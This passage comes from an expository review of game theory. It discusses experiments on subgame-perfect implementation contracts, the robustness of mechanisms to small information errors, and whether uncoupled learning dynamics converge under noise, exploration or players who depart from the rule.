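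A more direct test removed the seller's right to challenge a "high" announcement. This reduced lying by 15.6 percentage points when both partners knew the value, and in sessions that ended with such rounds, the rate of lying fell to 7.1 percent. Since telling the truth now earned 35 for certain, a buyer who thought a lie had a 58.7 percent chance of being challenged would expect to earn only 1.5 more by lying, so a mild preference for honesty could be enough to make him tell the truth. This simpler contract cannot replace the original in general, because it works only if just one party's preferences depend on the state of the world or the parties' preferences are perfectly correlated.

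Honesty seems to have mattered in the original contract too. In the sessions with paid beliefs, 73 percent of the time that buyers told the truth, they expected to lose money by doing so. This preference for honesty is stronger than the one Ortner assumes, since his players choose honesty only when it costs them nothing.

Buyers remained fearful even with experience, partly because a buyer who always lies never finds out how sellers respond to the truth. Just over a quarter of buyers in the longer sessions lied in at least 90 percent of rounds, including all of the last ten, and these buyers told 64 percent of all lies. Eric Maskin suggested that people who write their own contract would discuss how to play it, which might reassure the buyer, but the experiment did not allow such discussion.

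### When both sides are slightly unsure of the value

In the other rounds, the buyer and the seller each saw a separate signal of the good's value that was wrong 5 or 10 percent of the time.

| Signal errors | Buyers with a high signal who announced "low" | Sellers with a high signal who challenged "low" | Sellers with a low signal who challenged "low" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 93.4% | 4.8% |
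| 5% | 45.9% | 85.2% | 20.7% |
| 10% | 52.2% | 88.6% | 18.8% |

In further sessions with 1 percent errors, buyers lied roughly as often as they did with 5 percent errors. Removing the challenge to "high" announcements helped less than before. In sessions that ended with 10 percent errors, 27.0 percent of buyers with a high signal still announced "low".

Very small signal errors can matter because a challenge changes the buyer's beliefs about the good's value. Suppose everyone tells the truth and a buyer with a low signal announces "low". If the seller challenges, the buyer concludes that her signal was high. Their signals are equally reliable, so he now thinks the good is equally likely to be worth 70 or 20. Its expected value is 45, so he finds an offer at 25 attractive. The seller can foresee this, so she challenges even if her own signal is low and gets 50 instead of 10. Truth-telling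 is therefore no longer an equilibrium, even if the signals are wrong only one time in a million.

This explains the extra challenges better than the extra lies. In the equilibrium that Aghion and colleagues focus on, self-interested sellers sometimes make false challenges, but buyers always tell the truth. They predict more lies only when they add buyers who will give up money to punish a seller for challenging them. Even with the noise, sellers challenged over 85 percent of lies, so buyers again lost money on average by lying.

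*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) proves that the problem extends beyond this contract. The theorem covers any multi-stage mechanism with finitely many states and strategies that implements a choice rule when the state is common knowledge. If the rule is not Maskin monotonic, there are arbitrarily small errors in what players know about the state under which the mechanism also has a bad sequential equilibrium, whose outcome in at least one state does not approach the right one as the errors vanish. In Moore and Repullo's type of mechanism, some arbitrarily small errors also eliminate the truthful equilibrium.

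The buyer and seller's pricing rule is not monotonic. When the good's value rises from 20 to 70, trading at a price of 10 does not become worse for either of them relative to any alternative. So a monotonic rule that led to this trade at a value of 20 would also have to lead to it at a value of 70, where they want a price of 35.

Unlike these information errors, trembles do not make players unsure of the state. If the buyer knows that the good is worth 20, a mistaken challenge does not change his mind, and he rejects an offer at 25. Information errors also differ from the payoff doubts that Fudenberg, Kreps and Levine studied, which allow for a few players who enjoy telling the truth. In the 2012 theorem, each player's payoff depends only on the state and the final outcome, so the theorem does not need such players.

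### Players who know their own preferences

The theorem allows players to be unsure of their own preferences and other people's. Eccles and Wegner (2016), in *Robustness of subgame perfect implementation*, argue that people usually know what they want and are uncertain only about others. They prove that if so, any rule that players can implement by moving in turn over two stages survives small information errors, but mechanisms with more stages often do not.

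In one example, a firm offers a worker a high or a low wage, which the worker accepts or declines. Some workers have a good outside option and would decline the low wage. If everyone knows the worker's type, the firm offers each worker the lowest wage they would accept. This rule is not monotonic, so the 2012 theorem applies.

Suppose a worker is worth 100 to a firm, which can offer a wage of 60 or 40. If the firm thinks the worker will accept 40, then by offering 40 instead of 60 it gains 20 if it is right and loses 40 if it is wrong. It therefore offers 40 as long as its chance of being wrong is below one third. A small error in the firm's information leads to an occasional refusal but doesn't change its strategy.

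The outcome can be much worse if the firm knows the worker's type and the worker is slightly unsure of it. In one equilibrium, the firm offers everyone the high wage. Workers would treat an unexpected low offer as evidence that they have a good outside option, so even those with a poor one would decline it.

The same distinction matters for the buyer and seller's contract. Suppose the buyer knows the good's value for certain, the seller's signal is wrong 1 percent of the time, and, as in the experiment, the two possible values are equally likely. The contract then has an equilibrium in which a buyer with a high-value good lies only 0.9 percent of the time, and a seller with a high signal challenges a "low" announcement 63 percent of the time. If buyers never lied, the seller would attribute any conflict between the announcement and her signal to an error in the signal and would never challenge,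 so buyers would start lying.

However, in another equilibrium buyers always announce "high", because the seller, whatever her signal, would treat a "low" announcement as a lie and challenge it. A buyer whose good is worth 20 therefore announces "high", pays 35 and loses 15, because he would lose 25 by telling the truth. This contract has three stages, so Eccles and Wegner's guarantee does not cover it.

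### Retaliation against a justified challenge

In the Melbourne experiment, a buyer caught lying could pay 45 to reduce the seller's payoff by 75, or 60 cents per dollar. The researchers made retaliation expensive on purpose. Estimates from related data suggest that people will pay 17 to 46 cents to take a dollar from someone who has justifiably challenged them.

In *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*, Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) studied a contract under which retaliation was far cheaper. A seller who made a high effort produced a good worth 260 to the buyer, who could announce its value as any multiple of 20 from 100 to 300. Announcing the true value led to a price of 190, and announcing 240 led to a price of 175. If the seller challenged the announcement, the buyer paid a fine of 250 and could then buy the good for 5 more than he had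 announced. If the buyer rejected this offer, the seller also paid a fine of 250.

Suppose the buyer announces 240 and the seller challenges. If the buyer accepts the offer at 245, he gains 15 and the seller gets 495. If he rejects it, he forgoes the 15 and she loses 250. Rejecting the offer therefore reduces her payoff by 745 and costs him 15, or about 2 cents per dollar of her loss.

Buyers rejected 80 percent of the new offers, according to an earlier version of the study, *Handing Out Guns at a Knife Fight* (2014). Random mistakes cannot easily explain such a high rate. Under the logit rule, for example, a buyer who gains by accepting an offer would reject it less than half the time. The paper adds that random mistakes should have led buyers to accept offers they ought to have rejected.

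A seller should challenge an announcement of 240 only if she thinks the buyer will accept the new offer more than 57 percent of the time. Fehr and colleagues report in their online appendix that sellers challenged only 18 percent of these lies. After a high effort, buyers told small lies 54 percent of the time. A challenge rate of 18 percent was still high enough to make the lie worse for the buyer, on average, than a truth that nobody challenged. The lie saved him 15 if the seller let it pass, but left him 320 worse off if she challenged and he rejected the offer. It would have been profitable only if sellers challenged it less than about 4.5 percent of the time.

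In a version with much smaller fines, buyers still rejected 65 percent of the offers that followed small lies, and they told the truth only 34.5 percent of the time. This may be because retaliating costs buyers so little. Even with no fines at all, a buyer caught announcing 240 could make the seller lose 245 by rejecting the new offer, at a cost of 15, or about 6 cents per dollar of the seller's loss. The new offer has to lie between two neighbouring values to separate liars from honest buyers, so retaliating always costs less than the gap between those values.

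Another version reduced the initial price by 20 for every announcement, which made it more costly for buyers to provoke a challenge. After a high effort, small lies fell to 16 percent, and sellers challenged 58 percent of announcements of 240. But buyers still rejected 80 percent of justified challenges. In the first five rounds, pairs lost an average of 7.9 in total, although they could have guaranteed themselves a gain of 90 without the contract. In the next five rounds, they gained an average of 97.9. When people could choose, pairs kept this version only 35 percent of the time and the low-fine version 36 percent.

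Fehr and colleagues then designed a contract that also gives the seller a reason to retaliate. Both parties announce the value at the same time. If their announcements differ, the seller pays her fine and then decides whether to challenge the buyer. Because she has already paid the fine, a rejected challenge costs her only the price she would otherwise have received. With the same prices and fines as before, she should challenge an announcement of 240 if she thinks the buyer will accept the challenge more than 35 percent of the time, whereas the earlier threshold was 57 percent. She may also be angry that his lie led to her fine. This contract produced high rates of truth-telling and efficiency in the experiment, although in theory the parties can sometimes settle on the same false announcement.

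### More stages or fewer

Dilip Abreu and Hitoshi Matsushima proposed mechanisms that need only small fines but require a longer chain of reasoning. The designer splits a decision into many equal parts and fines whoever first departs from the truth. For example, suppose a player could gain 8 by lying about the whole decision, and the fine is 1.5. If there are four parts, lying about one of them gains 2, so the fine is too small to deter the lie. Splitting the decision into eight parts reduces that gain to 1, which is less than the fine. But players must then reason through eight steps and trust one another to do the same.

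Sefton and Yavas tested sequential versions of this idea in 1996. Their mechanisms with 8 and 12 stages did worse than the one with 4, Aghion and colleagues report, even though only the longer ones were incentive compatible. A later experiment by Katok, Sefton and Yavas found that people use only a limited number of steps of backward induction or elimination. Doubts about each step also compound, like the errors in the step-by-step division of 20 units, so adding stages can weaken a mechanism overall even when it improves incentives.

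*Getting dynamic implementation to work* (Chen, Holden and colleagues, 2023) presents two-stage simultaneous-report mechanisms that can implement any choice rule that assigns one outcome to each state, provided the players know the state. The proof assumes that the players are rational and that this is common knowledge at the start. After a move that this assumption rules out, a player may believe anything about the others, whereas backward induction requires her to keep believing that they are rational.

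In experiments, a simultaneous-report mechanism led people to tell the truth whether or not they had complete information. It produced higher efficiency and more truth-telling than several earlier mechanisms, and people were willing to use it when given a choice. It also led to efficient investment when both parties had to invest before trading.

Chen and colleagues prove that their mechanisms are robust to small amounts of incomplete information about the state. This robustness must have limits, because the 2012 theorem covers every finite mechanism of this kind. If the choice rule is not Maskin monotonic, some arbitrarily small information errors still create a bad sequential equilibrium. A designer who uses such a mechanism therefore needs to consider which errors participants are likely to make, especially about their own preferences.

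## Does learning still converge when noise persists or one player departs?

Players who learn from repeated play don't have to trust one another's reasoning, because each can adjust to what happens. A designer may therefore prefer to give them a learning rule and wait for play to settle. Persistent noise in the payoffs players observe, endless experimentation with other actions, or a player who doesn't follow the rule can interfere with this. To judge the effect of each disturbance, the designer first needs to know what learning can achieve without it.

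### What learning cannot do even without mistakes

A learning rule is uncoupled if each player's choices depend only on her own payoffs and on past play (*Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*). Best responding, the logit rule and multiplicative weights are all uncoupled. Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell proved that no smooth uncoupled rule leads to Nash equilibrium in every game. Their theorem, as restated in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning* (2026), covers rules that work in continuous time and respond only to the players' current strategies. The theorem also requires small displacements from the equilibrium to shrink at an exponential rate.

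Their proof uses three players, but two are enough to show the idea. Suppose Ann and Ben each show heads or tails. Ann gets 1 if they match and 0 otherwise. Ben gets 0 if they match, 1 if he alone shows tails, and b if he alone shows heads. In equilibrium, Ben shows heads half the time, which makes Ann indifferent, and Ann shows heads with probability b/(1 + b), which makes Ben indifferent. Ann's probability is 50 percent if b = 1 and 75 percent if b = 3.

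Ann doesn't know b, so when Ben is at 50 percent, her rule can't move her from 50 percent, because b might be 1, or from 75 percent, because b might be 3, or from any value in between. So if she drifts slightly from her equilibrium strategy while Ben stays at his, her rule doesn't bring her back. The same is true of Ben, who doesn't know Ann's payoffs. The strengths of these self-corrections are therefore both zero, and they add up to the sum of the system's eigenvalues, which describe how quickly small displacements grow or shrink. Since that sum is zero, the displacements can't all shrink at an exponential rate.

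Players can get around the theorem by using randomness and memory. *Self-stabilizing uncoupled dynamics* (2014) reports a later result by Hart and Mas-Colell that a random uncoupled rule can succeed in every game that has an equilibrium without randomisation, if players remember the last two rounds. Rules that use only the last round fail in some games with three actions per player. Under one successful rule, a player repeats her action if no one changed actions between the last two rounds and hers was a best response. Otherwise she picks at random. Play continues this way until it reaches an equilibrium by chance, which can take a very long time. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) proves that for n players with two actions each, any uncoupled rule needs a number of rounds exponential in n in the worst case, even to get close to an equilibrium.

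Players can also keep extra records, such as the recent trend in their payoffs. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that for any game with an isolated equilibrium in which every player randomizes over all their actions, some rule of this kind reaches it from nearby starting points and still works if the payoffs change slightly. But each such rule fails in some other game. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes two four-player games that have the same payoff matrices and equilibrium but differ in who affects whom. A rule that anticipates trends can reach the equilibrium in only one of them.

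Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that if players know everyone's payoffs, a learning rule can in principle converge by choosing an equilibrium and moving all the players straight towards it. But computing that direction is as hard as finding the equilibrium. They conjecture that if some rule always converged and each of its steps were quick to compute, there would be a fast algorithm for every problem in PPAD, the class that contains finding a Nash equilibrium. They also show that the usual style of proof is unlikely to settle the conjecture.

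### Noisy payoffs push players to extremes

Most work on noisy payoffs concerns a family of rules called follow-the-regularized-leader. Each player keeps a score for every action, which is the total payoff it would have earned so far. She then picks the strategy x that maximises

(average score under x) − h(x),

where h penalises strategies that put nearly all the probability on one action. A common choice of h produces multiplicative weights. Without noise and in continuous time, a player's total regret never exceeds the difference between the highest and lowest values of h. For multiplicative weights with two actions and a learning rate of 1, that is only ln 2, or about 0.69, however long she plays.

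Noise in the observed payoffs accumulates in the scores, but Bravo and Mertikopoulos (2014), in *On the robustness of learning in games with stochastically perturbed payoff observations*, found that a player's regret per round still vanishes at any noise level. They also found that dominated strategies die out, and that strict equilibria remain stable and attract nearby play. In two-player zero-sum games where the equilibrium mixes all actions, the players' average strategies still converge to it.

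The strategies players use from round to round behave very differently from these averages. Suppose a player has two actions with equal payoffs in every round, but she observes each payoff with an independent error whose standard deviation is 1. She uses multiplicative weights with a learning rate of 0.1. The difference between the two actions' total observed payoffs is then a random walk, whose typical size grows with the square root of the number of rounds. The chance that she puts more than 99 percent of the probability on one action is about 0.1 percent after 100 rounds, 75 percent after 10,000 and 97 percent after a million.

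*The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games* (Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos, 2025) proves a similar result for every game and every noise level. Each player comes arbitrarily close to a pure strategy (a single action, with no randomisation) in finite time. She may later leave it, but she keeps returning to some pure strategy. Play can therefore converge only to a pure equilibrium, and the individual states that are stable and attracting are exactly the strict equilibria.

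Strict equilibria hold up well under noise because the accumulated payoff difference grows faster than the accumulated error. If one action in the example were better by 0.1 per round, its score would lead by 1,000 on average after 10,000 rounds, while the accumulated error would typically be about 141. Cauvin and colleagues note that strict equilibria and stable states no longer coincide in some other models of noise. The form of the noise can matter as much as its size, as with Bergin and Lipman's error rates.

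In zero-sum games with a fully mixed equilibrium, play under these rules cycles around the equilibrium forever if there is no noise. With noise, play drifts outwards on average, and the average time it takes to return is infinite. *Multi-agent learning under uncertainty* (Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2025) shows why with two simple games in which each player chooses a number. In the first, one player gets −xy and the other gets xy. If both move in the direction that raises their own payoff, they circle the equilibrium at (0, 0) at a constant distance. A random push is as likely to point outwards as inwards, but a sideways push also moves them further out. With noise of size σ, the average squared distance therefore rises by 2σ² per unit of time. If σ is 0.1 and the players start at distance 1, the average squared distance reaches 3 after 100 units and keeps growing.

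In the second game, each player's payoff falls with the square of her own number, so she always moves back towards zero. The average squared distance settles at σ², or 0.01. Starting from distance 1, the players need at most 16 units of time on average to come within 0.2 of the equilibrium, whereas the average time in the first game is infinite.

The second game is very easy because zero is a dominant strategy for each player. But Lotidis and colleagues prove a similar result for all strongly monotone games, in which the players' payoff gradients pull them back towards equilibrium at least in proportion to their distance from it. This class includes some standard models of firms that compete by choosing how much to produce. Shrinking the learning rate over time can remove the remaining fluctuations in these games, but learning then becomes very slow.

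These outward drifts are consistent with Bravo and Mertikopoulos's result about averages. If b = 1, Ann may show heads almost every time for a long stretch, then tails for another, and still average 50 percent heads. Whether the right average is enough depends on what the designer needs. An inspector may visit two sites equally often over a year, but if she spends a whole month visiting only one, the manager of the other can notice and safely cheat.

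### Exploration stops the cycling but moves the equilibrium

Players who never stop exploring avoid these extremes. In smooth Q-learning, each player keeps a running estimate of each action's payoff and chooses between actions by the logit rule with a fixed precision β. Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove (2021), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Multi-Agent Competition*, prove that play always converges in weighted zero-sum games on networks, where each player plays a two-player game with each of her neighbours. Play converges to the game's only logit equilibrium, in which each player responds by the logit rule to the others' noisy choices. This holds for any number of players and any positive amount of exploration.

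The reason is that a logit equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of a slightly different game, which Ma (2026) describes in *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games*. In that game, each player receives a bonus of 1/β times the entropy of her strategy. Entropy is zero for a pure strategy and highest, at ln m, when she plays each of m actions with equal probability. The bonus pulls players away from pure strategies, so play that would have circled the equilibrium spirals inwards. Ann's rule now corrects her own drift, which Hart and Mas-Colell's argument ruled out for a rule that has to stop at the exact Nash equilibrium. But the bonus pulls her towards 50 percent even when b = 3 and she should be at 75 percent.

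Suppose the column player pays the row player these amounts:

| | Column: A | Column: B |
|---|---|---|
| Row: A | 3 | 0 |
| Row: B | 0 | 1 |

In the Nash equilibrium, both players choose A a quarter of the time. In the logit equilibrium with β = 1, the row player chooses A 51 percent of the time and the column player 26 percent, and the column player could gain 0.27 a round by always choosing B. With β = 10, they choose A 28 and 23 percent of the time, and neither could gain more than 0.03 a round by switching strategies. In any game, a player with m actions can gain at most (ln m)/β by switching from a logit equilibrium, because her strategy maximises her payoff plus a bonus between zero and that amount.

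A designer can therefore get as close to Nash equilibrium as she likes by raising β, though convergence takes longer. Ma sets the exploration level in proportion to the permitted error ε and reaches a strategy profile within ε of equilibrium after a number of steps roughly proportional to 1/ε. The result covers network games with a fixed number of stages and assumes that players know the whole game and see one another's current strategies. It is therefore better as a method for computing an equilibrium than as a model of people who know only their own payoffs.

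Play can converge even when players start with different strategies. *Regret Minimization in Population Network Games* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) studies large populations of such players, who apply the logit rule to their average regrets. Members of the same population face the same average opponents, so later experience outweighs their different starting points and they come to behave alike. Play then converges to the unique logit equilibrium in weighted zero-sum games. In weighted potential games it converges to a connected set of logit equilibria, and in simulations the initial differences seemed to affect which equilibrium the populations reached.

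### The damage from a player who departs from the rule

The results so far assume that everyone follows the same kind of rule. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo (2025), in *Corrupted Learning Dynamics in Games*, drop this assumption and measure how far each player departs from the rule. In each round, they add up the absolute differences between the probabilities the rule recommends and those the player uses. A player's total deviation C is the sum over all rounds. It can rise by at most 2 per round, which happens when she plays an action to which the rule gave no probability.

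Their rule is an optimistic version of follow-the-regularized-leader. It counts the latest payoffs twice, which amounts to forecasting that the next round will resemble the last one. If both players in a zero-sum game follow the rule, their strategies change slowly, so the forecasts are good and each player's total regret stays below a constant however long they play. Against an arbitrary opponent, regret can grow with the square root of the number of rounds.

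Regret can refer to the strategies that the rule recommended or to those the player actually used, and the two can differ by as much as her own total deviation. With payoffs between −1 and 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds for player 1 are

recommended play: √(C₁ + C₂)
actual play: √(C₁ + C₂) + C₁.

The square root arises because the regret of the recommended strategies is at most about the square root of the sum of squared forecast errors. If the opponent deviates by an amount c in one round, the payoffs shift by at most c. Because c never exceeds 2, its square is at most 2c, so a total deviation of C adds an amount of order C to the sum. The players also react to the disturbance, which could make later forecasts worse. But the recommendations can move only a limited amount, because each player's regret bound falls as her own recommendations move more, and in a zero-sum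 game the two regrets cannot add up to less than zero.

Now suppose a player ignores the rule's recommendation 1 percent of the time for a million rounds. Her probabilities differ from the recommended ones by at most 0.02 in each round, so her total deviation is at most 20,000. The leading terms of the bounds on player 1's total regret are then:

| Who errs | Recommended play | Actual play |
|---|---|---|
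| Nobody | a constant | a constant |
| Player 2 | 141 | 141 |
| Player 1 | 141 | 20,000 |
| Both | 200 | 20,000 |

An opponent's mistakes therefore add about 0.00014 per round to the regret of a player who follows the rule, while her own can add as much as 0.02. That limit is close to what she can lose. If one action pays 0 and all the others pay 1, playing the bad action in 1 percent of rounds loses 10,000 in total, or 0.01 per round. Tsuchiya and colleagues prove that no learning rule can avoid a linear loss from a player's own deviations in every game, or improve in general on the square-root loss from an opponent's deviations.

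The square root helps only modestly when the error rate is constant. Over a million rounds, the standard guarantee against an arbitrary opponent, √T, is 1,000, so the new bound is only about seven times better. Both grow at the same pace, because the total deviation grows in proportion to the number of rounds. The new bound helps far more if the mistakes stop. If an opponent ignores the rule for the first 100 rounds and then follows it, the total deviation is at most 200, and the bound stays at about 14 however long the game lasts.

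Convergence is also weaker under a constant error rate. The players' average strategies are within about (C₁ + C₂)/T of a Nash equilibrium, and this bound is roughly proportional to the error rate. If both players err 1 percent of the time, it is 0.04, whether they play a million rounds or a billion.

In games with more players, the same paper bounds swap regret, a stricter measure that compares each action with a replacement for it. The bound again grows with the square root of the other players' deviations and linearly with the player's own, so average play stays close to a correlated equilibrium if deviations are rare.

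Zhou, Dong and Wang (2025), in *Pointwise Convergence in Games with Conflicting Interest*, prove that players' actual strategies, not only their averages, can converge to Nash equilibrium despite deviations. Their result covers many zero-sum games and the related class of harmonic games, but it requires the total deviation over all future rounds to be finite. An error rate that falls like 1/t² meets this condition, but one that falls like 1/t or stays at 1 percent does not.

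These rules usually require knowing how large payoffs can be. *Scale-Invariant Fast Convergence in Games* (Tsuchiya, Luo and Ito, 2026) removes this requirement. It keeps the square-root protection in two-player zero-sum games, but not in its result for many players.

### One player can ruin an efficient outcome

The guarantees against departures protect a player's own payoff or keep average play near an equilibrium. An engineer who controls a wind farm, where each turbine slows the wind for those behind it, instead wants the highest total output. Shah and Marden (2026), in *On the Fragility of Efficiency*, ask whether learning can still maximise the players' total payoff if one of them doesn't follow the learning rule. They study completely uncoupled rules, under which players know only their own past actions and payoffs.

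The algorithm being tested is an established one in which every player is either content or discontent and remembers a baseline action and payoff. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and ε is a small number.

1. A content player repeats her baseline action, but tries another with probability ε^c, where c is at least the number of players.
2. If her action and payoff match the baseline, she stays content. Otherwise she accepts the new action and payoff u as her baseline with probability ε^(1−u), and becomes discontent if she does not.
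3. A discontent player chooses at random and becomes content with the result with probability ε^(1−u).

With ε = 0.001, a player accepts a payoff of 0.8 about 25 percent of the time, 0.5 about 3 percent of the time and 0 only 0.1 percent of the time. Play settles when everyone has accepted the same combination of actions. Each acceptance probability is a power of ε, so multiplying the probabilities adds their exponents, and the players are most likely to settle on the combination with the highest total payoff. They leave a settled combination only when someone experiments, which is equally rare at every combination. As ε goes to zero, only the combinations with the highest total payoff keep a positive share of the time. This result holds in any game where every group of players can affect the payoff of somebody outside it.

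Shah and Marden apply it to a prisoner's dilemma:

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.8 |
| B | 0.8, 0 | 0.2, 0.2 |

If both players follow the algorithm and ε is very small, they end up cooperating at (A, A), with a total of 1, although B is strictly dominant for each of them. By a rough calculation, they spend about two thirds of their time at (A, A) when ε = 0.001 and c = 2.

If one player instead chooses at random in every round, the other's payoff keeps changing and she keeps becoming discontent. In the limit she is always discontent and also chooses at random, so all four combinations are equally common and each player averages 0.375. The four combinations are also equally common when two tit-for-tat players occasionally make mistakes.

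The algorithm is almost as fragile if a player follows it but slips 1 percent of the time. A slip then occurs every hundred rounds on average and unsettles both players, who need about a thousand rounds to settle again at ε = 0.001. They are therefore settled only about a tenth of the time. Reducing ε makes this worse, because players then take even longer to accept anything.

A player who always cooperates by choosing A causes a different failure. The other player earns 0.5 from A and 0.8 from B, so they settle on B. The total payoff falls to 0.8, and the cooperator gets nothing.

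### Why no rule of this kind is robust

Perhaps a better algorithm could cope. Shah and Marden prove that no completely uncoupled rule can do so in every game of this class. The case of a player who acts at random is trivial, since no rule for the others could keep her at the best action. The case of a stubborn player is more informative. In their example, player 3 always plays B, which leaves the other two with these payoffs:

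| | Player 2: A | Player 2: B |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1: A | 0, 0.1 | 0, 0.9 |
| Player 1: B | 0.1, 0 | 0.1, 0.1 |

Players 1 and 2 get their highest total payoff, 0.9, when player 1 plays A and player 2 plays B. But player 1 gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B, whatever player 2 does. Normally a dissatisfied player would act at random, which would change the others' payoffs and restart the search. Here player 2 cannot change player 1's payoff, so player 1 settles on B and the two get a total of 0.2.

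If the 0.9 becomes 0, player 1's best choice becomes B, but nothing she can observe changes, since she still gets 0 from A and 0.1 from B. A rule that uses only her own actions and payoffs must lead her to the same choice in both games, so that choice is wrong in at least one of them.

A self-interested player can also gain by running the prescribed rule on false payoffs. Suppose player 1 in the prisoner's dilemma replaces her payoffs of 0, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with 0, 0.01, 0.02 and 0.9. The false total is then 0.52 at (A, A) and 0.9 at (B, A), so any rule that maximises the total leads play to (B, A), where her true payoff is 0.8 rather than the 0.5 she gets at (A, A). The same argument shows that no completely uncoupled rule that maximises total payoff is incentive compatible in all these games. The owners who lied to their own bidding software exploited the same weakness.

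### Protecting a player and protecting the group

The positive and negative results are compatible because they concern different goals. A rule can fully protect the player who follows it while the group's total payoff falls. When player 1 always cooperates in the prisoner's dilemma, the other player moves to B. A no-regret rule would do the same, since B earns her 0.8 and A only 0.5, but the move is a failure if the goal is the highest total payoff.

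The two lines of work also assume different information. Tsuchiya, Ito and Luo let each player see what all her actions would have earned on average, while Shah and Marden's players see only what they actually earned. Seeing the average payoff of each action would not have helped player 1 in the three-player example, because she cannot learn from her own payoffs how much player 2 loses when she chooses B.

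To make the right choice, player 1 would have to learn something about player 2's payoffs, and Shah and Marden suggest that robust rules may need communication or coordination. Player 1 could choose correctly if player 2 could report that she gets 0.9 when player 1 plays A and 0.1 when player 1 plays B. But player 2 could send the same report if she really got only 0.15 when player 1 plays A, in which case player 1 would have to play B to achieve the best total. The designer would then need a mechanism that gives player 2 a reason to tell the truth.
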